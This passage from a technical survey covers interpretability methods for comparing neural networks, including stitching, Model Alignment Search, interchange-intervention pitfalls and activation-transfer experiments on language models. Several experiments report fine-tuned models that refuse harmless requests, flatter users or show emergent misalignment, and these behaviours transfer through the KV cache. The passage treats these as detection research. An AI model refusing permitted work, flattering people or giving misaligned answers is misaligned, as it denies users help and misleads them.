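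Grant also trained GRUs on strings of additions and subtractions that started with the number of operations to perform. The count from the mark-printing task transferred well to and from the number of operations remaining, but less well to and from the running total. The running total could reach 20, while there were never more than ten operations. Limiting the comparison to totals from 1 to 10 improved transfer a lot, but it still worked less well than for remaining operations. This suggests that the networks encode a number that goes down by one at each step differently from a number that can jump.

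Such differences can be harmless. Suppose one network encodes the counts 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 3 along some direction, and another encodes them as 1, 4 and 9. Both can count perfectly, but no rotation and scale factor will map one code onto the other, so their MAS score will be low. As with similarity scores, the right baseline is the score between harmless replicates.

### Why stitching can succeed with fewer dimensions

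Grant compared how many dimensions each method needed to transfer behaviour between GRUs trained to print one mark per item. DAS and MAS could compress the relevant information into about four dimensions. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map, which can pass on only two independent combinations of the sender's neurons.

To see how stitching manages with less, write each model's activation in rotated coordinates, z₁ for the sender and z₂ for the receiver, with the coordinates that affect behaviour first. A stitching map W then becomes

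z₂ = Q₂WQ₁⁻¹z₁ = Xz₁

If only the receiver's first coordinate affects its behaviour, the map sets that coordinate to

x₁₁z₁₁ + x₁₂z₁₂ + x₁₃z₁₃ + …

where x₁ₖ is an entry in the first row of X and z₁ₖ is the sender's k-th coordinate. Nothing in the formula limits the sum to coordinates that the sender itself uses. If the colour classifier carries shape in its second coordinate without using it, a map with x₁₁ = 0 and x₁₂ = 1 gives the shape classifier exactly what it needs from the sender's behavioural null space.

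MAS discourages this solution through its swaps within each model. If MAS selected the colour classifier's shape coordinate, swapping that coordinate between two inputs would not change the classifier's answer. The training objective requires the answer to follow the source input, so the loss for that direction would stay high.

Stitching is also easier than MAS because it replaces the receiving model's whole activation, so the map needs to produce only one suitable activation for each behaviour. MAS replaces only part of the activation. The rest varies from input to input, and the transferred part has to produce the right behaviour whatever values the rest takes. In the worked example, model 1 should print five marks whether its activation is (5, 1), (5, 4) or (5, −2).

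The comparison still favours stitching somewhat, because Grant reported stitching only in the direction used for training and MAS in its worst direction. The two methods are closely related. If MAS swaps every coordinate between models of the same width, combining its rotations as Q₂⁻¹Q₁ gives an ordinary stitching map from model 1 to model 2. The methods differ when MAS leaves some coordinates in place.

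Leaving out the null space doesn't reveal which feature of the input a model relies on. If the prediction is only that the target model will do what the source model would have done, the colour and shape classifiers might pass in all four directions. As in stitching, the rotations could line up the code for red with the code for square. Moving "red" into the shape classifier would then produce the label for squares, as predicted, even when the source input was a red circle. MAS would show that the models encode their decisions interchangeably, although they base those decisions on different features. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to test both models for the shape variable with DAS, or compare their answers on conflicting images.

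The shared coordinates in MAS may also include irrelevant activity. Grant recommends keeping the number of coordinates small to reduce this problem. A swap can combine parts that never occur together in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with such off-distribution activations.

### Cost and later versions

Stitching needs a separate map for each direction between each pair of models, or n(n − 1) maps for n models, while MAS needs n rotations. For 10 models, stitching needs 90 maps, Procrustes needs 45 alignments because each works in both directions, and MAS needs 10 rotations. MAS probably doesn't reduce computing time by as much, because its loss for 10 models still covers 100 directions of transfer.

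Grant tested only pairs of models. For a pair, stitching in both directions and MAS each need two matrices. With more models, it might be harder to find a code that suits all of them, or the extra models might help to isolate what they share. This matters to a developer who wants to compare a new model with a set of trusted ones.

An early version of the work, presented at a 2025 workshop, described the maps as invertible linear transformations. The October 2025 version uses rotations with a scale factor in all its experiments. Restricting the maps this way makes a successful transfer more informative, because the counting experiments had shown that a general linear map can fit two different programs. The later version also adds the experiment with toxic and non-toxic language models. Grant also has a variant of the loss for networks that researchers can record from but not alter, such as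 brains. The counting results come from only a few seeds per task, so independent replications would be valuable.

### Other ways to compare procedures

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm. Their method doesn't require writing out the algorithm or moving activations between the models. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two models use the same algorithm, each model's activations should be at least as close to the other model's as to those of its own variants.

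In each of n rounds, they check whether model 1 is at least as close to its own variant as to model 2, then make the same check for model 2. If s is the number of times the answer is yes, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models are indistinguishable, each check is like a coin flip, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

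Sun and Toneva first tested the score on transformers with known, hand-written algorithms. The models had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two counted its entries. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

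They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to about 3 billion parameters, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different internal components. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the reason is unclear.

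Researchers can therefore use congruity to compare models without knowing which algorithm to test for. But they must first work out which components matter for the task, which can take a lot of effort. The score also relies on activation similarity, so a high value doesn't show that one model can use the other's activations, which MAS tests directly.

A simpler method is available when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) runs a base model and a specialised version of it on the same input, then copies activations from the specialised model into the base model. If the specialised behaviour appears, the copied activations contain the information that produces it. This method doesn't learn a rotation, so it can't create a false match between unrelated directions. It does assume that neurons have mostly the same meaning in both models, which is much more plausible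 for a fine-tuned model than for a replicate.

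## Checking that an intervention reflects normal operation

An interchange intervention can produce the predicted output through computations in later layers that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. This can happen because the intervention combines activation values from two runs, and the network may never produce that combination on an ordinary input. Stitching has the same weakness, since detectors can often distinguish mapped activations from normal ones.

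### How a swap leaves the normal range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use geometry to prove that swaps can create off-distribution activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2, or about 1.41, from the origin.

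Rotating the activations first, as DAS does, doesn't help when they fill a disc, because rotation leaves the disc unchanged. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every swap. In such a box, each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Features in real networks are often correlated, so their activations rarely fill a box.

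An off-distribution activation can still be meaningful. In the colour and shape example, swapping only the shape part of an activation may create the code for a red circle. None of the original images produces that activation, but it is the one that would tell the two classifiers apart.

Grant, Han and colleagues measured how far three kinds of intervention move activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

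- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between the activations for two kinds of input.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Boundless DAS swaps coordinates as DAS does, but also learns how many to swap.

The earth mover's distance between two sets of activations is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to form the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger between altered and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations, which served as the baseline. Such methods can still have high behavioural accuracy, so a good interchange accuracy is no evidence that the activations were normal.

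### Harmless and harmful deviations

A deviation is harmless for many purposes if it lies in the behavioural null space. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the activation h by weights W, and the deviation v satisfies Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so nothing after that layer changes.

A deviation may also have no effect on later layers because they use only part of the information in a coordinate. Suppose they use only its sign, and its value is usually 2 for small counts and 5 for large ones. Swapping a 2 into an activation for a large count creates an unusual combination, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same. This deviation is harmless if the researcher only wants to identify which coordinates affect the output. It could mislead someone studying an intermediate layer, which may respond to the change even though it has no effect on later layers.

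A harmful deviation can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant, Han and colleagues construct a network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three neurons is positive, and to class B otherwise:

n₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A inputs produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), and both sums are 0. Neuron n₃ is 0 in all four cases.

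The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the sum to 0.5 and changes the answer to A, as predicted. But all of the 0.5 comes from n₃, which the network never uses to recognise class A. A researcher who looked only at the answer would think the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism.

The same intervention can also cause a change that the test doesn't observe. Suppose the network has a third class, C, and also receives a number c that depends on the context. It gives A a score of n₁ + n₂ + 0.5n₃, B a score of 0.25 and C a score of n₃ + c − 1, and a tie between A and B goes to A. After the intervention, the answer is A when c is below 0.75 and C when c is higher. On the original inputs, C would win only if c were above 1.25. If every test used a low value of c, the intervention would look successful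 even though it had made the network more likely to answer C. Tests of a language model can miss such changes too, because they can't cover every possible context.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how swapping activations along a direction found by search can create a pathway to the output that the network doesn't normally use. In their toy network, an input x produces the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Only the third neuron carries the signal from input to output. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

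Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, so their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally changes the target's activations to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred the source input, but the third neuron hasn't changed. The swap used the difference between the two inputs in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second neuron, which is normally dormant.

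The researchers then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, with sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the names, so that swapping it would make the model choose the wrong name. They searched the residual stream and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. An earlier study had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activation are also disconnected, because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers to 768 before passing them on.

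The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The figures in brackets are interchange accuracies.

| What they copied from the source | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0%) | 124% (55%) |
| Learned direction | 47% (4%) | 141% (75%) |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% (0%) | 128% (63%) |

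In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the researchers instead removed the part that can't be read by the attention heads responsible for choosing the name. The learned direction worked nearly as well without it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the geometry of activations. They also show that a good direction can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the toy network, swapping the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping only what remains after the removal gives 1.8. If what remains is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 again, but the same is true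 for the misleading direction. The test therefore can't single out the third neuron, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also consider an accuracy of 4% a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 itself answers correctly about 92% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that consistently removes half of the model's preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

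Another criticism concerns a second experiment, which found directions that changed a model's answer about a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this method only finds a way to make the model return a particular answer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

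The MLP layer may really contain two relevant parts whose effects normally cancel, which is harder to rule out. Suppose a network's output is the sign of h₁ − h₂ + h₃, and h₁ always equals h₂. If the target's activations are (1, 1, 1) and the source's are (3, 3, −1), copying only h₂ from the source into the target gives (1, 3, 1). The output changes from 1 to −1, matching the source, even though h₁ and h₂ together never affect the output in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in GPT-2 because they could find an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that finding such a direction is little evidence of what the layer learned.

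### Comparing a part with the whole

Copying the whole activation is a useful control because it requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a learned part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations, and let w measure how much a small change in each coordinate would change the output. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by about

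(w · d)(Δ · d)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the approximate effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than this total only if the combined effect of the remaining directions has the opposite sign.

The subspace illusion occurs in two dimensions when Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The inputs differ only in a coordinate that the output ignores, so copying both coordinates has no effect. But copying only along the direction halfway between the two axes changes the output by ½, and copying only along the perpendicular direction changes it by −½.

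Tanyel and Ayvaz tested distributed alignment search (DAS) on 14 language models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, across 90 tasks. The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer. With this objective, DAS at the last activation before the output had a larger effect than copying the whole activation on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

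By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has an excess, since its effect is 141% compared with 124% for the whole activation. The direction carries information the model uses, but part of its measured effect may come from the training objective. A stronger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction is the right one.

### Maps that are too flexible

A swap that produces a normal-looking activation can still mislead if the map between network and procedure is too flexible. With the unrestricted nonlinear maps in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, a swap could in principle produce an ordinary activation that leads to the predicted answer, so measuring distance from natural activations wouldn't reveal the problem.

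With rotations, the first layer of the object-matching network had fitted the procedures better than later layers did, but this difference also disappeared with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps a dilemma, and see no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a nonlinear code for a causal variable, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use one. Rotations are therefore a reasonable default for language models.

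Sutter and colleagues could reach perfect interchange accuracy with simpler maps as the Pythia models were trained further. To help decide how flexible a map should be, a researcher could therefore try increasingly complex maps on both the trained model and an untrained copy. The most informative maps would be those that fit the trained model much better than the untrained one.

### Pulling swapped activations towards recorded ones

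Besides restricting the map, researchers can penalise it for creating unusual activations. Grant introduced a counterfactual latent loss for this purpose in work on Model Alignment Search. Suppose a swap should change a network's count from 3 to 5 while it is still reading items. The researcher looks up activations that the network produced after reading five items, and averages them to get a reference activation h_CL. If ĥ is the swapped activation, the loss is

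L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the reference, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Researchers can add this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual loss for incorrect behaviour.

Grant designed the loss for comparisons in which one network can be read but not altered, such as a brain or a model whose owner shares only recorded activations. Researchers can put the read-only network's activations into the other network and observe the resulting behaviour, but they can't do the reverse. For the reverse direction, the loss uses recorded activations in place of the behavioural test.

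To check whether this works, Grant treated one of two counting networks as if it could not be altered during training, then made the swaps into it. Maps trained only on behaviour did poorly in that direction. Adding the counterfactual latent loss worked better than two forms of stitching and preserved accuracy in the other direction. To make the final check in a real brain, researchers would still need a way to stimulate neurons.

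Grant, Han and colleagues applied the loss to Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. At a small weight, the loss brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. The original dataset contained few activations with exactly the right values, so the researchers generated a matching text for each swap. Doing this is practical for a well-defined task but would be difficult for open-ended conversation.

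In a simulation with ten classes, the loss was applied only to the coordinates that affected behaviour, and the map was trained without a behavioural loss. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant features was 0.007, compared with 0.032 when training on behaviour alone, and interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. The maps also worked better on classes outside their training data. Across 30 maps, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes.

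A smaller distance doesn't guarantee that a swap uses the normal route, because the reference is an average, and the network may not process an average of normal activations in the normal way. In the earlier example with three neurons, averaging the two class A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The neurons sum to 0 for this average, so the network assigns it to class B.

### Checks to run

The first check is to measure how far swapped activations are from natural ones in the receiving network. The natural activations should have the variable values that the swap is meant to produce, and the distance between two sets of natural activations provides a baseline. The average distance can hide a few extreme cases, so it also helps to record how far each swapped activation is from its nearest natural neighbour.

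If the distance is large, Grant, Han and colleagues suggest a way to test whether the deviation matters:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the swapped one.
2. Fit a flat surface through them using their main principal components.
3. Project the swapped activation onto this surface. The difference between the swapped activation and its projection is the deviation v.
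4. Add v to many natural activations, including some from other contexts, and run the rest of the network.
5. Treat v as harmless only if the outputs barely change.

This method is approximate, and it can miss effects in contexts that the researcher didn't include.

It also makes sense to start with a rotation and swap as few coordinates as the task allows. If the learned swap has a much larger effect than copying the whole activation at the same place, the researcher should repeat the training with a target for the size of the effect. Searching the residual stream is safer than searching inside an MLP layer, because information from earlier layers can bypass the MLP layer but not the residual stream.

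To compare with an untrained network, the researcher has to train a new map on it. To test a single component, they can randomise only that component's weights, as Makelov and colleagues did.

Held-out inputs should differ from the training inputs in more than wording. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS could overfit when its training data contained only a few names. New names and sentence templates test for this overfitting. Unfamiliar combinations of variable values test whether the map works beyond the cases it was trained on. Repeating the swaps in longer prompts and on other topics can reveal changes in behaviour that the original test didn't trigger.

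## Running causal transfer tests on large language models

The clearest causal transfer results come from small networks, on tasks where every swap has one right answer. Language models have much wider layers and generate open-ended text, which makes the tests harder to run and interpret. Grant's comparison of toxic and non-toxic models is the most direct attempt so far to use such a test for safety.

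### Toxic and non-toxic models

Grant fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, into three toxic and three non-toxic versions. The training text came from online comments, conversations with chatbots, and pairs of chatbot answers that people had ranked. A text counted as toxic if it had any toxicity label, tried to get round a chatbot's safeguards, or was the less preferred of two answers. Each version trained for 10,000 steps on either toxic or non-toxic text.

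The transfer test used Model Alignment Search, which learns one rotation per model:

1. Take openings of 32 tokens, both toxic and non-toxic, and let each model continue them for 64 tokens. Record 1,000 completions and their activations.
2. For each pair of models, draw 10,000 swaps. Each swap combines two completions with a random position between 10 and 54.
3. Replace the shared part of the target model's activations with the source model's, at every position up to the chosen one.
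4. Feed the target model the rest of the source model's text, and count how often it predicts the next token that the source model wrote.
5. Train the rotations to raise this accuracy, then report the accuracy in the worst direction.

Toxic models exchanged activations more successfully with each other than with non-toxic models. Non-toxic models did not do significantly better with each other than with toxic ones. Grant suggests that developers could diagnose a new model by comparing it with models already known to be toxic or non-toxic. Based on these results, they would need the known toxic models, because comparisons with non-toxic models alone would not have separated the two groups.

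However, the same pattern could arise if toxic models write more predictable text. In step 4, the target model reads the source model's words, so it can predict many of the next ones whatever activations it received. Suppose every model predicts 60% of the tokens in toxic models' text and 50% in non-toxic models' text, and the swaps make no difference. A pair of toxic models would then score 60%, and a pair of non-toxic models would score 50%. A mixed pair would also score 50%, because Grant reports the lowest-scoring direction.

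A baseline without any swap would test this explanation. The target model would read the same text with its own activations, and the researcher would report how much the swap improves on that result. A second control would keep the text in step 4 but take the activations from a different completion by the same source model. If those activations helped just as much, the swap would be transferring a general style rather than the content of a particular text. Such a transfer could still be useful for detecting toxic models.

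The two groups also differ in more than toxicity. An answer can be less preferred because it is vague or wrong, so the "toxic" models learned partly from text that was poor but not toxic. To find out whether the test detects toxicity specifically, a researcher could fine-tune more models on two harmless styles, such as formal and casual comments, and check whether the test separates them just as well. Using more models per group would also help, because three is close to the minimum for any significant result and Grant computes the error bars as if pairs that share a model were independent observations.

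### Transfer between unrelated models

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to move activations between Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Google's FLAN-T5-base. A small nonlinear network learned to map one model's middle-layer activation for a question to another model's activation for the same question. Cárdenas Piepereit then checked, on 20 held-out questions, whether the mapped activation was closest to the receiving model's activation for the same question.

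The next test put the mapped activation into the receiving model while it wrote up to 25 tokens after the prompt "Answer:". A trial succeeded if the activations for the generated text were closer to those for the original question than to those for the other 19. As a control, the experiment repeated each trial with the activation for a different question. The causal test used 30 trials per pair:

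| Sender → receiver | Retrieval (chance 5%) | Causal effect, right question | Causal effect, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 → Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 → Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 → FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Retrieval worked about equally well for the first three pairs, but only one of them showed a causal effect. Mistral is larger than the other receiver and, unlike it, has no instruction tuning. The best layer for an injection may also differ between them. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

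The only positive result is fragile. It is based on seven successes with the right activation and none with the wrong one, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016, or 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. With six successes, the corrected value would have been 0.094. The 30 trials used only ten questions, with three random seeds each, so as few as three questions could account for all seven successes.

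Even in successful trials, the receiving model usually didn't answer the question. An activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and one about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about animals' legs. The transfer apparently conveyed a broad topic but not the question itself.

Similarity scores were a poor guide in this study. For the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA was 0.013 to 0.015 with trained weights but 0.81 to 0.82 with random, untrained weights. Procrustes similarity rose from about 0.11 to 0.95. Only the mutual nearest-neighbour score was higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30 against 0.05 to 0.06. Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that very large activation values are responsible, but the small number of inputs probably matters too. The comparison used at most 48 concepts, and with so few inputs, random activations in layers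 about 800 neurons wide would have an expected CKA of about 0.94. The untrained models' high CKA is therefore not evidence that they had anything in common.

### Exchanging stored activations with a fine-tuned model

In a larger experiment, *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) moved the KV cache between base models and their fine-tuned versions without a learned map. The KV cache stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each earlier token in each attention layer. The model uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. Because each pair of models has the same design and nearly the same weights, one model can use the other's cache directly.

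The tests used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 12 behaviours each with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Each base model then generated text using the fine-tuned model's cache, and each fine-tuned model generated text using the base model's cache. Each reported rate comes from 860 to 3,000 completions.

When the base model read a fine-tuned model's cache, it generally picked up response habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests. Flattery and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly more widely, also transferred to a large extent. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none on its own, but did so 4.8% of the time when it read the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Giving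 the fine-tuned models the base model's cache mostly removed these behaviours.

Skills, such as extracting records from text in a fixed format, mostly did not transfer. Fine-tuning had changed how the model computes its answer from the cache more than it had changed the cache. A failed transfer therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning left a model unchanged.

This is stronger evidence than the toxicity experiment, because the models wrote their own text and the researchers measured the behaviour itself. But it may not extend to every kind of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache when learning rates were higher or training changed all the weights. Some exchanges also damaged the output. When fine-tuned models read the base model's cache in a task that turned sentences into structured commands, 17% to 41% of their completions collapsed into repetition.

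### Joining separately trained language models

The best evidence of transfer between models that don't share a base comes from Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used small models, each trained on separate text in a single language. For each layer, they fitted one rotation on translated sentences, then applied it, without further training, to prompts such as "The capital of France is". They took the English model's activation at one country's name, rotated it, and inserted it into another model at a different country's name.

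A trial succeeded if this made the first country's capital more probable, even if the model didn't give that capital as its answer. About half of trials would succeed by chance. Across 870 combinations of countries per language, the success rate was 66% to 85% for the five receiving languages. Activations from the receiving model itself gave 76% to 98%, random activations with matching statistics gave about 50%, and unrotated English activations did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer for each language by how well it worked, which may have raised the figures slightly. But they fitted the rotation on a different task, so it can't have learned to produce the answers.

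A negative result shows why such controls matter. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* mapped activations from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters into one with 410 million. The mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own. On 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning, replacing the receiver's activations gave these results:

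| What went into the receiver | Answers containing the right phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing (normal operation) | 8.8% |
| The receiver's own activations | 8.8% |
| Mapped activations, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from the wrong question | 0.6% |
| Random activations of normal length | 0% |

Putting back the receiver's own activations changed nothing, so the replacement procedure itself did no harm. Replacing them with mapped activations ruined the answers, and mapped activations for the right question were hardly better than those for the wrong one. Adding a small amount of the mapped activation to the receiver's own made no clear difference. This part of the test is weak because the receiver had already read the question and a smaller model had little to add.

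Stitching whole models gives more encouraging results when the models are from the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined Google's 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models about three quarters of the way through. When the larger model supplied the early layers, the joined model's prediction loss was 8% higher than the smaller model's. When the smaller model supplied them, the loss was 39% higher than the larger model's.

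Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, joined models from different families by mapping one model's final activations into another's output head, the table that turns an activation into a score for each token. Qwen2.5-7B combined with Llama-3-8B's output head answered 70% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, as many as Qwen alone and more than Llama's 58%. Because Qwen had already done nearly all the computation, this result is weak evidence about whether the two models reason alike.

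Accuracy fell to 0% when the activations came from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network. But the output head is designed for final-layer activations, so a model's own middle-layer activations might fail there too. The result would be more informative if the mapped activations had first passed through the receiver's remaining layers.

### The cost of searching for a match

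A full rotation has about 2.4 million entries for a layer with 1,536 neurons, as in Grant's model, and 67 million for a layer with 8,192. Storing it is easy, but training it takes many swaps, and each swap requires running the receiving model and backpropagating through its later layers. Grant's 10,000 swaps give roughly 320,000 token predictions, fewer than the number of adjustable values in either rotation. The final test should therefore use completions not used in any training swap.

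Researchers must also choose which layers to compare. Two 80-layer models have 6,400 possible layer pairs, and testing them all on one machine would take almost nine months if each test took an hour. For a model and its fine-tuned version, comparing only layers with the same number requires 80 tests. For other models, researchers can test every eighth layer in each, which requires 100 tests, and then search more finely around the best pairs.

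Besides learning only the directions to swap, there are other ways to reduce the computation each test needs. Chen and colleagues trained their maps to reproduce the receiver's activations, which avoids backpropagating through either model, and used SVCCA to choose the receiving layer. Zhou and colleagues calculated their rotations directly, without gradual training. These shortcuts select for similar activations rather than matching behaviour, so they are best for finding candidates to test causally.

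The search may also fail because a layer in one model has no single counterpart in the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to rebuild each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all the layers in another. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, the mixtures usually drew on a band of neighbouring layers, and limiting them to one layer made the match worse. The best mixture also varied with the input. A failed transfer between two layers is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

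### Open-ended text has no single right answer

After a swap in a counting network, the researcher knows exactly how many marks should follow. But if the swap transfers "toxicity" between two conversations, many replies would fit. Grant used the source model's next tokens as the right answer, which scores a different insult, or a paraphrase of the same one, as a failure.

Short factual prompts, like those in the experiment with capitals, avoid the problem but cover only a narrow range of behaviour. Another option is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to all possible next tokens. Loos and Eberle scored these 0 when they matched the base model's and 1 when they matched the fine-tuned model's. This score does not require a single right token, but it can change without a visible change in behaviour. They therefore also generated many completions and measured how often the behaviour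 occurred.

*Weight Patching* gives a base model and its specialised version the same input. This also removes the need to decide what should have happened on an altered input, because the specialised model's behaviour is the prediction.

### Information spread over many tokens

Most of the information that determines an answer may be at tokens a researcher would not think to swap. Loos and Eberle transferred the cache one token at a time and found that most of the effect came from a few positions, mainly in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and the markers that separate speakers. The user's words contributed little. For misalignment and flattery, the effect depended heavily on whether the last token of the prompt was included.

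*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found something similar when comparing base models with their later versions. Several base models judged the truth of negated statements badly, although a simple classifier could read the truth almost perfectly from their activations. Further training corrected the answers. From the middle layers on, moving activations between versions transferred this correction only at the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of four models.

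Swapping the activations at every token, as Grant did, avoids guessing the right position. But it also moves much of the source text's content, which makes a success harder to attribute to a particular trait. Moving the cache gradually can show where the effect arises, provided the researcher tests both directions.

Different tokenisers add another difficulty. Across 23 of the larger model pairs that Gorbett and Jana tested, the share of exactly matching tokens correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the generated text. The pairs that worked well all matched on at least 67% of tokens, while those that failed matched on at most 24%. Gorbett and Jana had aligned tokens by their position in the text when fitting the map, but this didn't prevent the failures. Tokenisers also tend to differ between model families, so other differences between families may explain part of the correlation. Zhou and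 colleagues succeeded with entirely separate vocabularies by matching whole sentences and swapping at one chosen word, which suggests that different tokens are less of a problem when a test doesn't require continuous text.

### Access and replicates

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a closed model, because its owner normally provides only text and sometimes a few token probabilities. Some companies sell embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text, and Gorbett and Jana mapped these between providers. But the embeddings come from models built to produce them, so they don't reveal the inner layers of a company's chatbot.

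The developer could run the tests itself or let an outside evaluator run them on the developer's computers. It could also share recorded activations without the weights, which is enough for Grant's version of the method for read-only networks.

Even with full access, there are rarely enough replicates to tell what a normal transfer score is. Repeating only the fine-tuning makes replicates practical to train, especially with LoRA, and Loos and Eberle trained 36 fine-tuned models for their main experiments. A developer could use a similar amount of compute to train harmless replicates of one fine-tuned model and run the same transfer test on each.

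## Finding what fine-tuning changed inside a model

Model diffing methods try to describe what fine-tuning changed inside a model, while similarity scores and transfer tests can show only that it changed. Model diffing works best when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Most neurons then keep their meaning, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's, neuron by neuron.

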